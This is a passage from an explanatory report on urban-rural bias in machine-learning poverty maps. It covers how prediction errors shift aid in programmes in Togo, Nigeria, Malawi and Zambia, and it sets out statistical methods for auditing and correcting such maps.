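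Uncertainty ranges can also hide an urban-rural gap. Pettersson and colleagues designed theirs so that 90% contain the true wealth value, but they point out that this is guaranteed only for the population as a whole, not for each group. If 60% of places were rural, for example, the ranges could reach 90% overall while containing the true value for 96% of rural places and only 81% of urban ones.

Both studies that measured errors in level found that models overestimate rural wealth, but the studies disagree about which group is harder to rank.

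| Study | Countries | Outcome | Direction of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aiken and colleagues, satellite study | Ten, including the United States | Assets, consumption or income | Rural wealth too high; ranking worse for rural places in three countries and urban places in seven |
| Ru and colleagues | East Africa | Welfare | Rural welfare too high |
| Koh and colleagues | 23 in Africa | Assets | Correlation lower in rural areas |
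| Aiken and colleagues, phone study | Côte d'Ivoire and Togo | Phone users' assets | Correlation lower for rural people in one country, similar in the other |
| *Decision-Centered Evaluation of Machine Learning Poverty Maps* | Sri Lanka | Principal-component score | Ranking worse in urban areas |

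## How prediction errors change who receives aid

To turn a wealth map into a list of recipients, officials average the predictions over each village, ward or district, rank the places by wealth, and select the poorest first until the money runs out. A prediction error changes who receives aid only if it moves a place across the cut-off. A map with good accuracy scores can therefore still exclude many of the poorest places, even if a map with worse scores would include them all.

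### Mistakes at the cut-off

Three measures describe how well a selection matches the places that are poor according to a survey:

precision = poor places selected ÷ all places selected

recall = poor places selected ÷ all poor places

exclusion error = 1 − recall

If a programme selects exactly as many places as there are poor ones, it includes one less-poor place for every poor place it leaves out. Precision (the share of selected places that are poor) therefore equals recall (the share of poor places that are selected).

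Suppose a programme can pay four of ten invented villages. Each of the two maps below has a single error.

| Village | Surveyed wealth | Map 1 | Map 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| B | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| C | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| D | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| E | 28 | 24 | 28 |
| F | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| G | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| H | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| I | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| J | 80 | 80 | 45 |

Map 1 puts village E 4 points too low, which moves it below D. The programme therefore pays A, B, C and E, so precision and recall are both 75% and the exclusion error is 25%. Map 2 puts village J 35 points too low, but J is still far above the cut-off, so the programme pays the right four villages. Yet R-squared is higher for map 1 (0.997) than for map 2 (0.77). The exclusion error also does not measure how poor the excluded village is. Paying E instead of D counts as one mistake, and so would paying J instead of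 A, although that would be a far worse use of the money.

Under a fixed wealth line, shrinkage alone can exclude eligible places. A programme that pays every village with wealth below 30 should pay five villages. If a third map shows D at 31 and E at 34, the programme pays only A, B and C. Its precision is 100% because all three are eligible, but its exclusion error is 40% because it misses two of the five eligible villages.

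### Simulated programmes in ten countries

Aiken and colleagues also simulated aid programmes in their ten-country study. In each of the 100 random splits, they selected the 20% of held-back places with the lowest predicted wealth and compared them with the 20% that were poorest in the survey data. Choosing places at random would get 20% right.

| Programme | Correct selections, range across countries |
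|---|---|
| Poorest fifth of all places | 54–71% |
| Poorest fifth of rural places | 38–73% |
| Poorest fifth of urban places | 46–65% |

The national programmes missed between 29% and 46% of the poorest places. Governments often run programmes that cover only villages or only towns, and these tended to do worse, because the model's ability to tell villages from towns doesn't help when all the places are of one kind.

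The simulations also show how the map divides aid between towns and villages. The next table gives the rural share of the places a national programme would select. Differences are in percentage points, calculated before rounding.

| Country | Using survey data | Using the map | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peru | 97.4% | 92.4% | −4.9 |
| Colombia | 88.9% | 84.7% | −4.2 |
| Honduras | 99.7% | 96.3% | −3.5 |
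| Kenya | 90.9% | 87.6% | −3.3 |
| Nigeria | 93.1% | 90.7% | −2.4 |
| Mexico | 90.2% | 88.5% | −1.7 |
| Indonesia | 97.8% | 96.5% | −1.3 |
| India | 100.0% | 99.3% | −0.7 |
| United States | 50.0% | 52.1% | +2.1 |
| Philippines | 90.3% | 93.6% | +3.3 |

The rural share of selected places was about 1 to 5 percentage points too low in eight countries and 2 to 3 points too high in the other two. Shifts of this size can be large for the smaller group. In the Philippines, towns should make up 9.7% of the selected places but make up only 6.4%, so they lose about a third of their share. These figures count places, so the shift in spending would also depend on how many people live in each place.

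Only a small part of the error shows up in the urban-rural balance. At least 29% of the places selected in each country were selected wrongly, but in Peru only 7.6% of the selected places were towns. Even if all of those towns were mistakes, about three-quarters of the wrongly selected places would be villages. Separate urban and rural cut-offs, covered later, can correct the balance but cannot identify the poorest villages.

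### Two errors that pull in opposite directions

Aiken and colleagues propose two causes for the shifts. One is that predictions are pulled towards the average, which makes poor villages look richer. The other is random error at the cut-off. In every country except the United States, about nine in ten or more of the poorest places are rural. A place dropped by mistake is therefore nearly always a village, but its replacement may be a town, so aid moves from villages to towns.

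The other cause is the model's reliance on how built-up a place is, which ranks poor urban neighbourhoods as too wealthy and so moves aid from towns to villages. The researchers think that both causes operate in most countries and that the second is stronger in the Philippines and the United States. Their comparison with random noise supports this, since adding noise to surveyed wealth moved aid away from rural areas in those two countries, while the satellite map moved aid towards them.

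A country's correlation between wealth and urban status is not enough to predict the direction of the shift. Mexico (0.51) and the Philippines (0.53) have similar correlations, but their shifts have opposite signs. India (0.30) and the United States (0.28) are also close, and their shifts differ too. A simpler explanation for India's shift is that almost all of its poorest fifth is rural, so errors can do little except reduce the rural share.

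The researchers also tested both causes by comparing the 100 splits. Rural areas should have received less aid in splits where predictions were more compressed than usual, and more aid in splits where predicted wealth followed predicted urban status more closely. The correlation between compression and rural aid had the expected sign in all ten countries but was stronger than 0.13 only in Kenya, at −0.31. The correlation for the second cause was 0.47 in the United States, 0.19 in the Philippines and close to zero elsewhere. With 100 splits, a correlation below about 0.2 is hard to distinguish from chance. Both causes are plausible, but this test clearly supports each of them in only one country.

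### When the yardstick misses poor places

All these exclusion errors are calculated as if the survey measure were correct. The Sri Lankan study described earlier shows that large errors can arise before a model makes any prediction. *Decision-Centered Evaluation of Machine Learning Poverty Maps* simulated a programme for the poorest quarter of the country's smallest administrative areas, as ranked by an asset index from the 2012 census. A model using phone and satellite data identified 83% of these areas, while a ranking by night lights alone identified 45%. Testing the model on a random split, instead of on whole divisions held back from training, would have made its result look 4.1 points better.

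The study then compared the asset index with official estimates of consumption poverty for 331 larger divisions. Only 17 of the 25 poorest divisions by consumption were also among the 25 poorest by the index. A programme meant for people with low consumption could therefore miss eight of the 25 even if the model predicted the index perfectly. The study does not test the model directly against consumption, so the 83% measures how well the model reproduces the index and may overstate how well it would find people with low consumption.

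### Togo

Togo's government used a satellite map to decide which rural areas could receive emergency cash. It launched the Novissi programme in April 2020 and first paid about 510,000 people around the capital, selecting them mostly by whether the voter register listed them in an informal occupation. The government had no social registry, and the 2011 census had not recorded household wealth.

For a rural expansion later that year, the government worked with the charity GiveDirectly and a research team. *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid* (Aiken, Bellue and colleagues, 2022) describes how recipients were chosen in two stages. The researchers first calculated a population-weighted average of Chi and colleagues' wealth predictions for each of Togo's 397 cantons, the smallest administrative units, and the programme selected the poorest 100. A second model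 then used phone records to estimate how poor each subscriber in those cantons was. The programme paid those it estimated to be poorest, 138,585 people according to the case study *GiveDirectly and Center for Effective Global Action*.

The money covered 29% of people in the 100 cantons, so the researchers measured how many of the poorest 29% each method would miss. They used a phone survey of 8,915 subscribers to assess the actual programme and a national household survey to assess a hypothetical nationwide one. The rural expansion used only the phone model to choose people, and the results for the other methods come from simulations.

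| Method | Exclusion error in the 100 cantons | Exclusion error nationwide |
|---|---|---|
| Phone model | 53% | 50% |
| Poorest occupations | 59% | 48% |
| Poorest prefectures | 61% | 55% |
| Poorest cantons | 67% | 52% |
| Lowest phone spending | 68% | 60% |
| Random choice | 70% | 71% |
| Informal workers, as in the first phase | 78% | 76% |

Choosing whole cantons worked almost as well as the phone model nationwide, but it was barely better than chance within the 100 cantons the programme had picked. The programme had already used most of the useful differences between places to pick those cantons, which left only differences between neighbours.

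The 53% does not measure how well the satellite map chose the cantons. The phone survey covered only subscribers thought to live in the selected 100 cantons, so the calculation leaves out poor people in the other 297. The survey also used a poverty score that captured about 48% of the variation in consumption, and the team that built the system also evaluated it.

Many poor people dropped out before any model assessed them. Applicants needed a voter card and a phone, and only half of the people interviewed in rural areas in 2018–19 owned a phone. About 40% of registered voters in the eligible cantons tried to apply, and 72% of the subscribers who tried succeeded, with an average of four attempts per registration. If these steps were independent of each other and of poverty, out of 100 poor voters, 40 would try to apply, 29 would register, and the phone model would select about 14. The steps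 are not fully independent, so this estimate is rough, but it shows why a better model alone would have reached few more people.

The Togo study by Aiken and colleagues also simulated targeting with a full household registry. A well-calibrated score based on household characteristics would have missed 37% of the poorest people nationwide, compared with 50% for the phone model. But Togo had no such registry and could not have built one during the pandemic. The phone model was better than the options the government actually had, but this advantage depended on fresh data. When the model or phone records were about 18 months old, precision fell by 10 to 14%, nearly as much as the gain over choosing by location.

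### Nigeria

Nigeria's government faced a similar problem in 2020. It wanted to send cash to the urban poor, but its best poverty figures described whole states, and the country has only 37 of them for more than 200 million people. The government asked for help in comparing ways to choose smaller areas. Smythe and Blumenstock (2022), in *Geographic microtargeting of social assistance with high-resolution poverty maps*, compared targeting based on Chi and colleagues' map with targeting based on the 2018 DHS alone. The survey had reached only 13.8% of wards, so the survey-based method gave most wards the average wealth of surveyed households elsewhere in their district or state.

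The researchers checked both methods against a separate survey of 22,110 households. They simulated a programme that pays everyone in the selected wards and has enough money to cover about 7.3 million people, equal to a tenth of Nigeria's poor.

| People | Satellite map | Survey with gaps filled |
|---|---|---|
| Poor and paid | 6.75 million | 5.79 million |
| Not poor but paid | 0.60 million | 1.56 million |
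| Poor and not paid | 66.7 million | 67.7 million |

The map raised precision, the share of recipients who are poor, from 79% to 92%, so nearly a million more poor people would have received money. The exclusion error, the share of poor people who receive nothing, fell only from 92% to 91% because the budget was far too small for the number of poor people. When a programme can reach only a tenth of those in need, precision is the more useful measure of the map, and a larger budget would reduce exclusion far more than the map would.

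The map's advantage came from its coverage. In wards that the DHS had visited, the survey and the map were almost equally precise, at 92.3% and 91.9%. For choosing whole states, where the DHS has complete coverage, the survey did better, at 80% compared with 68%. The map was nearly as accurate in wards without DHS data, where its correlation with the separate survey was 0.76, as in wards with data, where it was 0.79, though its accuracy fell in very remote areas.

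Any method that selects whole wards would give some groups less than their share of aid, even with a more accurate map, because different groups live in different places. When Smythe and Blumenstock chose wards using the same survey they used to judge the results, Igbo speakers and households headed by women still received a smaller share of aid than their share of the poor population, while Hausa speakers received a larger one. Choosing wards with the satellite map produced gaps of similar size.

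The government used the map for a cash programme that began payments in January 2021 and was meant to reach a million recipients. Blumenstock says in *Micro estimates of wealth data can help tackle poverty* that officials used it to find the poorest urban wards. But the 92% figure covers towns and villages together and is based only on the 464 wards that both surveys had visited, about 5% of the total. In the ten-country study, Nigerian towns were harder to rank than villages, so the figure probably overstates how well the map works for an urban programme. It also comes from a simulation, not from records of who was paid.

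### Malawi

*Malawi COVID-19 Urban Cash Intervention Process Evaluation Report* (Paul, Msowoya and colleagues, 2021) describes how the government chose poor "hotspots" in four cities for its emergency cash programme, using city councils' profiles and older reports on income and housing. The World Food Programme and the International Labour Organization then used satellite images to check the choices in two of the cities, Blantyre and Lilongwe. Aiken and colleagues' ten-country study lists the programme among the real uses of satellite poverty maps, but the programme's own evaluation describes a much smaller role for satellites.

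The check confirmed 96 km² of hotspots in Blantyre and 163 km² in Lilongwe. It also found that the government had missed 3.5 km² of similar settlement in Blantyre and 12 km² in Lilongwe, or about 4% and 7% of the area that met the criteria. But both the government and the check could have missed poor households in better-looking areas, because the checkers looked for dense, poor-quality housing, which was also how the government had defined a hotspot. Privacy International's *COVID-19 Urban Cash Intervention* criticises the lack of transparency in how the hotspots were chosen and warns that people could be missed because of gaps in the data.

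Inside the hotspots, interviewers largely decided who received aid. They had two days in each area and a target of 30 registrations a day, so they registered only households that looked poor to them. A scoring formula then accepted 90% of the registered households, so it could do little to correct the interviewers' first impressions. Paul and colleagues warn that this could have wrongly included some households and wrongly excluded others, though most residents they surveyed considered the process fair.

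The largest measured loss came after households were selected. Names and phone numbers often did not match the mobile companies' records, and by the end of June 2021, 29% of eligible households had received no payment and 16% had received all three. The World Bank's *Implementing scalable safety nets* later reported that 138,000 of the more than 199,000 enrolled households had been paid. Malawi's household registry covered the countryside and was of little use for finding informal workers in cities, so the realistic alternative was to use council profiles without a satellite check.

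Global Evaluation Initiative's *Report Released* (2025) announced a newer evaluation, led by Malawi's government, of the payments' side effects, including those on work, access to financial services, and tension and violence within households. It does not settle how accurate the selection was. The Sri Lankan study and the study by Pettersson and colleagues, both from 2026, simulated their programmes. The latter tested aid rules that limit exclusion to a chosen rate.

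### Malaria spraying in Zambia

The same problem at the cut-off can arise without wealth predictions. Zambia's malaria programme sends teams to spray insecticide inside homes. To use the teams' time well, campaigns have often prioritised settlements with at least 25 buildings that could be homes. Planners count these buildings using datasets of outlines that computers or volunteers have traced from satellite images. Chamberlain, Pollard and colleagues (2025) applied the 25-building rule to four of these datasets in *Assessing the impact of building footprint dataset choice for health programme planning*.

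| Building dataset | Priority settlements |
|---|---|
| Ecopia | 30,749 |
| Google | 24,977 |
| OpenStreetMap | 20,330 |
| Microsoft | 12,982 |

The largest count was about 2.4 times the smallest, reported in the study as a variation of over 230%. At least one dataset qualified 35,861 settlements, but only 9,738 qualified under all four. The differences were greatest in rural areas. The Microsoft data gave less than 65% as many rural priority settlements as the Ecopia data in every province, and only 21% as many in Western Province.

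The choice of dataset affects villages more than towns because many villages are close to the cut-off of 25 homes. A village with 28 homes loses its priority if a dataset misses four of them. In the main urban centre of North-Western Province, OpenStreetMap had 6,123 possible homes and Google had 106,216, but the town qualified either way because both counts were far above 25.

The study's settlement outlines came from Ecopia's buildings, which could have favoured that dataset. But when Chamberlain and colleagues grouped each dataset's own buildings by distance, the largest count was still 2.4 times the smallest. They had no count from the ground, so the study cannot show which dataset is most accurate, and a high count may include buildings where nobody sleeps. The study also does not record which villages went unsprayed. Real campaigns have used several of these sources, including Ecopia's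 data in 2020–21 and Google's in two districts in 2022 and 2023, so a village could gain or lose priority from one campaign to the next even if its houses had not changed.

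## How to audit a dataset or map for geographic bias

An audit for geographic bias checks whether a dataset or map works worse for some kinds of places than for others. The auditor compares coverage, prediction errors and likely aid decisions across groups of places, using survey values that the model did not train on. The steps below are in the order an auditor would take them.

### State the decision and define the groups

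The auditor first writes down the decision that the map will serve, because this determines which errors matter. If a programme will pay the poorest fifth of wards, the auditor needs to know how many of them the map would miss in each group. If it will pay every ward below a fixed wealth line, signed error (predicted minus surveyed wealth) matters too. Without this step, an agency may approve a map based on an irrelevant score. In Sri Lanka, the main model in *Decision-Centered Evaluation of Machine Learning Poverty Maps* identified 86% of the 25 poorest large divisions but only 55% of the 100 poorest small areas. The two tests select different shares of places, so scale alone does not explain the drop, but the higher figure would mislead a ministry that planned to pay small areas.

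Next, before anyone sees the results, the auditor must choose the groups to compare, an urban-rural definition, and the size of gap that would be unacceptable. Otherwise, an agency that wants to keep its map can try several definitions and report the one with the smallest gap. Towns and villages are rarely the only groups worth checking, since a map can show no overall gap between them and still miss the villages of one ethnic minority.

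### Compare coverage and errors

For each group, the auditor calculates

coverage ratio = share of training labels ÷ share of population

with the same definition of the group in both shares. In the hypothetical country described earlier, half of the clusters but only a fifth of the people were in towns. The ratio is 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 for towns and 0.5/0.8 = 0.63 for villages. A low ratio is not evidence of worse predictions. But an auditor who skips this step and then finds large rural errors can't tell whether a shortage of rural labels is even a possible cause.

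The auditor then measures accuracy, signed error and exclusion error separately in each group, because each measure can miss a problem that another would reveal. For example, a correlation does not change if the predictions for every village are too high by the same amount, and the average signed error can be zero if large overestimates and underestimates cancel out.

The test places should also resemble the places where officials will use the map. In the Sri Lankan study, models trained on all provinces but one and tested on the omitted province found 94% of the poorest quarter of small areas in Western Province but only 46% in Northern Province, where choosing at random would find 25%. The national figure was 83%, so officials in the north who saw only that figure would overestimate how well the model finds poor areas there.

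### Put confidence intervals on the gaps

A gap between two groups may be due to chance, especially when one has few test places. If errors for single places have a standard deviation of s in both groups, the gap in average signed error has a standard error of

s × √(1/n_rural + 1/n_urban)

where n is the number of test clusters in each group. A 95% confidence interval extends about 2 standard errors either side of the measured gap. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real gap at the usual 5% significance level, the gap must be about 2.8 standard errors wide.

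The next table assumes 200 urban test clusters and a standard deviation of 0.6, which is typical of the ten-country study by Aiken and colleagues. The last column assumes an urban correlation of 0.65 and uses Fisher's transformation, z = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)), where r is the correlation. The standard error of z is about 1/√(n − 3).

| Rural test clusters | Smallest detectable gap in signed error | Smallest detectable gap in correlation |
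|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.39 | 0.58 |
| 50 | 0.27 | 0.34 |
| 100 | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| 200 | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| 400 | 0.15 | 0.16 |

In the ten-country study, gaps in signed error between groups of equal size were at most about 0.28, so an audit with 20 rural clusters would probably miss even the largest gap. Gaps in correlation are harder to detect. Koh and colleagues found correlations of 0.59 for urban clusters and 0.46 for rural clusters in new countries. An auditor would need about 485 test clusters of each kind to detect that gap reliably, which is more than most national surveys have available for testing.

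If a test set has very few places of one kind, no result can show bias against them. Suppose a map misses 40% of poor places overall, and the test set includes only three poor villages. The map would miss all three by chance 0.4³ = 6.4% of the time, so even that result would not meet the usual 5% significance threshold. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) calculates this kind of limit for groups of any size.

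Exclusion error needs especially large test sets because it is calculated only from the poor places. The ten-country study had 1,585 Kenyan clusters, and the poorest fifth included about 29 urban ones. A test set made up of a random quarter of the clusters would contain about seven of these. If the map missed three of the seven, the urban exclusion error would be 43%, with a 95% confidence interval from 10% to 82%.

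Medical auditors face the same shortage of data. *KAISEN* (2026), a tool for auditing models that predict patients' risks, estimates that an audit with 1,000 patients per group has a 15% chance of detecting a gap of 5 percentage points in the share of true cases that a model finds. With 8,000 patients per group, the chance is 73%. None of the 78 groups in its benchmark were that large, and the median group had 308 patients. *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2023) shows how to calculate the necessary numbers in advance, including for groups of unequal size.

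Neighbouring villages tend to have similar errors, so the table is optimistic. If 100 rural clusters lie in ten districts, ten in each, and errors within a district have a correlation of 0.2, they provide only as much information as

100 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.2) ≈ 36

independent clusters. The auditor can allow for this by resampling whole districts instead of single clusters. A computer draws districts at random with replacement, recalculates the gap, and repeats this perhaps 1,000 times. The middle 95% of the results gives the confidence interval, though it is unreliable when there are only a few districts.

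Testing many groups also produces false alarms. If an auditor tests 20 independent groups at the 5% level and none has a real gap, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (Cherian and Candès, 2023) gives methods for bounding the gaps in many groups at once.

### Decide what gap a fair map would have

Zero is not always the right benchmark, because any model that shrinks its predictions towards the average will make a poor group look too rich, even if it treats equally poor places in every group alike. *A fairness threshold is not a portable standard* (Jafta, Fabris-Rotelli and colleagues, 2026) studies a similar problem in yes-or-no decisions about people, such as whether to grant a loan. Its method compares pairs of people who have similar qualifications but live in different areas. A pair counts against the system if the person whose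 area has more members of a protected group gets the worse outcome. Even a fair system produces some of these pairs by chance, and the number depends on who lives where.

The auditor therefore simulates outcomes many times from a model of a fair system in the same population, and calculates

p = (1 + simulated scores at least as high as the real one) ÷ (1 + number of simulations)

If 3 of 99 simulated scores are at least as high as the real one, p is 0.04, and the auditor flags the system at the 5% level. The regulator must decide beforehand how much regional variation a fair system may have, because no one can tell from the data which differences are legitimate.

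Jafta and colleagues tested fairness audits in simulated cities of 800 people. Audits that ignored harmless regional clustering wrongly flagged 15.9% of fair systems. Audits that used a threshold from another population wrongly flagged up to 21.0%, while calibrating each audit on its own population reduced the rate to 3.4% to 6.2%. The calibrated audit still detected only 22.4% of unfair systems, so passing it would be weak evidence of fairness. These rates apply to the simulations and not to wealth maps, but copying another country's threshold for an acceptable gap could cause similar mistakes.

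### Repeat with another definition and another scale

A gap can change greatly when settlements on the edge of a city move from one group to the other. Here is an invented example:

| Type of place | Number | Average signed error |
|---|---|---|
| City neighbourhoods | 40 | −0.2 |
| Settlements on the city's edge | 20 | +0.3 |
| Villages | 40 | +0.1 |

If the census office calls the edge settlements urban, the average error is −0.03 in urban places and +0.10 in rural ones, a gap of 0.13. If it calls them rural, the averages are −0.20 and +0.17, a gap of 0.37. The edge settlements have the largest error, but neither gap shows this, and an auditor who uses only one definition could miss it.

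Changing the size of the areas can have a similar effect, which geographers call the modifiable areal unit problem. Suppose a map overestimates wealth by 0.3 in villages and underestimates it by 0.3 in towns. If every district is half urban and half rural, the errors cancel out in the district averages. The map would be suitable for choosing districts but biased for choosing places within them, and an auditor who checked only district averages would miss that bias.

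### Villages in India

In *From Bias to Accountability*, Matuszczyk, Barnes and colleagues (2025) reviewed AI systems that use geographic data and found few public audits of this kind. One of the earliest, *Under the Radar* (Kondmann and Zhu, 2021), examined India's scheduled castes and scheduled tribes, groups that the constitution lists as historically disadvantaged. Kondmann and Zhu used data on 525,255 villages to predict poverty and electrification from night lights and geographic coordinates, training their models in some states and testing them in others.

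They then matched each village with an above-median share of scheduled-tribe residents to a below-median village with similar poverty, electrification, population and location, and did the same for scheduled castes. A model may overestimate the wealth of every poor village, so comparing similarly poor villages removes most of that effect and leaves the difference associated with caste or tribe.

The table gives the difference in average prediction error between the group and its matched villages, in percentage points.

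| Group and model | Predicted poverty | Predicted electrification |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduled tribes, linear regression | +1.09 | −1.27 |
| Scheduled tribes, random forest | +1.21 | −0.90 |
| Scheduled castes, linear regression | −0.30 | +0.27 |
| Scheduled castes, random forest | −0.40 | +0.14 |

Among equally poor villages, an anti-poverty programme that used these predictions to choose villages would slightly favour those with more tribal residents and slightly disadvantage those with more scheduled-caste residents. Kondmann and Zhu suggest that tribal villages may have received less public investment in lighting, and that light from neighbouring areas may make some scheduled-caste villages look richer, but their data cannot confirm either explanation.

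The differences are small compared with the errors for single villages. The random forest explained 32% of the variation in poverty, which implies a typical error of about 18 percentage points. Splitting villages at the median may also dilute the effect, because more than half have no tribal residents and a village can be above the median with very few.

The reported significance is less convincing than the direction of the results. For poverty under linear regression, the caste difference is 0.30 points with a test statistic of 42.9, while the tribal difference is 1.09 points with a test statistic of 18.8. Both rows list the same number of villages, so the smaller difference would normally have the smaller statistic. The tests also treat villages as independent, although errors are correlated between neighbouring villages and the same village can be used as a match several times. Both models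 give the same direction for every difference, but they use the same night lights data, so this is not independent confirmation.

### Buildings in Tanzania and the Philippines

Gevaert, Buunk and van den Homberg (2024), in *Auditing geospatial datasets for biases*, checked four building datasets that aid agencies might use after a disaster: Google Open Buildings, Microsoft's building footprints, OpenStreetMap and Overture Maps. They created reference data by hand for a range of areas in two countries, according to Matuszczyk and colleagues. The three researchers then measured the share of real buildings that each dataset missed and the share of its mapped buildings that did not exist.

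Gevaert and colleagues measured fairness as equality of opportunity, which requires a dataset to include the same share of real buildings in every group. For example, a dataset that includes 90 of 100 real buildings in towns but only 60 of 100 in villages fails this test, even if every building it maps is real. They compared areas by wealth, population density, urban or rural share, and building size.

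Accuracy was lower than expected in both countries. Equality of opportunity was lowest between urban and rural areas. In Tanzania, it was also particularly low for density and wealth in OpenStreetMap and Overture Maps. OpenStreetMap and the Google buildings with a confidence score above 0.7 had the best balance between missing buildings and false ones, and the Google data was more consistent across areas. The biases differed between the two countries, so an audit in one is a poor substitute for one in the other.

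The wealth comparison used the Relative Wealth Index, a wealth map by Chi and colleagues. If that map puts a poor settlement in a richer group, the audit will too, which could hide or distort a real difference in coverage.

### Flood risk in Malawi

In *Auditing Flood Vulnerability Geo-Intelligence Workflow for Biases*, Masinde, Gevaert and colleagues (2024) traced errors through the whole system instead of testing only its output. The experimental system combined drone images, street photographs, building outlines and a social registry to find homes in Karonga district that floods could easily damage. They wrote a description of each dataset and a performance summary for each model, then compared them to find where housing types disappeared.

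The drone images included about 40 thatched roofs among 1,451 buildings. Their share matched conditions on the ground, so coverage was not biased. But the model found only 49% of thatched roofs, despite an overall accuracy of 81%, partly because thatch resembles bare ground from above. Overall accuracy is a poor guide when a group is this rare, because a program that labelled every roof in the area as iron would be right for 97% of the buildings and find no thatch. The 49% is also uncertain. Even if the test included all 40 or so thatched roofs, the 95% interval would run from about a third to almost two-thirds.

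The error in wall materials began with the labelled training photographs. Materials other than brick and concrete were rare in them, so the developers trained the wall model to recognise only those two. But in a survey of 955 households in one part of Karonga, about 26% had other or mixed walls, such as mud or bamboo. The model could only label these homes as brick or concrete, which the system treats as sturdier.

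Adding more thatched roofs to the training images might help with the first problem, but the second requires new categories as well as new examples. Masinde and colleagues recommend against using the system until its developers correct these biases. They did not measure any loss of aid, and they did not involve residents in the audit, which they acknowledge as a limitation.

### Finding clusters of errors without choosing groups

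All of these audits can miss a problem that does not follow the chosen groups, such as large errors along one drought-prone border. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *GEOBS*, offer software that looks for such patterns. It includes two existing scores and three new ones. For the new scores, the user marks each prediction as good or bad, and the software takes the places within a circle and divides them into squares, rings or sectors. It then compares the share of good predictions in each part, q, with the share in the whole circle, p:

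difference = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

The circle's score is the average of these differences, weighted by the number of places in each part. The score is zero if half of the predictions are good in every part, and 0.51 if 90% are good in the western half and 10% in the eastern half. Squares of different sizes can show the scale at which errors cluster, and sectors can show whether accuracy varies by direction.

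Wang and colleagues tested models that classify images or predict values such as population density and forest cover, but they did not test poverty prediction. A model's accuracy was not strongly related to its geographic bias scores. On a set of European land-use images, one model classified 97% correctly and another 74%, but the more accurate model's errors were more clustered among neighbouring images, with a clustering score of 97 compared with 13.

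A policymaker could use these scores to decide where to investigate, but not to decide whether a map is fair. The score of 0.51 would be the same if the bad predictions were in the western half instead, and it does not show whether the map makes places look too rich or too poor. The software also leaves out circles where the predictions are all good or all bad, because the formula can become infinite, so a district where the map is wrong everywhere could add nothing to the score.

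Survey data are also sparse for this method. The researchers chose circles with at least 100 places. Kenya's 2022 survey averaged 36 clusters per county, so a circle with 100 clusters would cover almost three counties. Users of wealth maps would need their own rule for a good prediction. Wang and colleagues count a numerical prediction as good if its absolute error is below the variance of all the errors. On a 100-point wealth index with a typical error of 12 points, the variance is 144, more than any possible error, so every prediction would count as good.

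### Auditing places without trustworthy labels

Every method above needs true values for comparison, and the places most in need of an audit often have none. It is tempting to compare the map with another map instead. But two maps that train on the same surveys and similar images can make the same mistakes. If A and B are their errors, the difference between the maps has a variance of

Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

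If each map's errors have a variance of 0.4 and the two sets of errors have a correlation of 0.8, the variance of the difference between the maps is 0.4 + 0.4 − 0.64 = 0.16. This would make the maps appear much more accurate than they are. If both maps overestimated every village's wealth by 0.3, comparing them would not reveal this bias.

Disagreement between maps is more informative, because at least one must be wrong. In *Uncovering large inconsistencies between machine learning derived gridded settlement datasets*, Sekara, Martini and colleagues (2025) found large inconsistencies between settlement maps from Google, Meta and Microsoft. Such a comparison can identify places to check, but not which map is right. Chamberlain and colleagues had the same difficulty in Zambia, where they had no ground count of homes, as did the researchers who disputed the accuracy of population grids.

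Treating one map as the truth can also make a more complete map look less accurate. Okyere, Lu and Brunn (2025) evaluated Google's and Microsoft's building data against OpenStreetMap in five cities, including Accra and Nairobi. If Google's data include a real building that volunteers have not yet drawn in OpenStreetMap, this kind of comparison counts it as false. Zindi's *Bias Bounty Mapping Equity Challenge* (2026) asked participants to measure gaps in Overture Maps across the United States, partly by comparing it with Microsoft's buildings. Overture takes some of its buildings from Microsoft, so both may be missing the same buildings, and comparing them can't detect those gaps.

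An auditor can often create independent labels for buildings by tracing them in high-resolution images, as Gevaert and colleagues did. Labels for wealth require interviews, because overhead images don't show whether a household owns a refrigerator or has savings. Besides assets, the interviews should cover the kind of poverty that the programme is meant to reduce.

An audit sample can be much smaller than a training set if it has one purpose. To estimate the average signed error in a district's villages to within 0.2 either way, with a standard deviation of 0.6, an auditor needs

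(1.96 × 0.6 ÷ 0.2)² ≈ 35

randomly chosen villages, assuming that their errors are independent and that the survey measures each village's wealth well. The auditor must keep these villages out of the training data. Measuring exclusion error or a difference in correlation would usually take many more.

Where interviewers cannot go, the auditor can report a range for the national exclusion error. Suppose such areas contain 15% of a country's poor places and the map misses 40% of the poor places elsewhere. The national exclusion error is then between 0.85 × 40% = 34%, if the map finds every poor place in the unsurveyed areas, and 34% + 15% = 49%, if it misses them all.

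## Correcting predictions and changing the training

An agency that finds urban–rural errors in a wealth map can adjust the finished predictions or train a different model. Adjustment takes little effort and can bring the split of aid between towns and villages close to what survey data would give, but it does little to identify the poorest villages. Several training methods meant to improve predictions for groups where the model is less accurate have done no better than standard training when researchers tested them on predicting wealth.

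### Shifting each group's average

Aiken and colleagues tried two adjustments in their ten-country study. Mean recalibration moves every rural prediction by one amount and every urban prediction by another:

new prediction = old prediction + (group's average surveyed wealth − group's average predicted wealth)

The analyst calculates both averages from the training places and applies the same shifts everywhere else. The table shows the result in two invented countries, each with a programme that can pay three of six places.

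| Place | Country 1: surveyed | Predicted | Shifted | Country 2: surveyed | Predicted | Shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Village A | 10 | 24 | 14 | 10 | 25 | 20 |
| Village B | 20 | 28 | 18 | 20 | 30 | 25 |
| Village C | 30 | 38 | 28 | 45 | 35 | 30 |
| Town D | 40 | 34 | 44 | 30 | 34 | 39 |
| Town E | 50 | 40 | 50 | 55 | 49 | 54 |
| Town F | 60 | 46 | 56 | 65 | 52 | 57 |

In country 1, predictions are on average 10 points too high for villages and 10 points too low for towns. Using the original map, the programme pays villages A and B and town D, although village C is poorer than D. After the predictions are shifted to remove these average errors, it pays A, B and C, the three poorest places.

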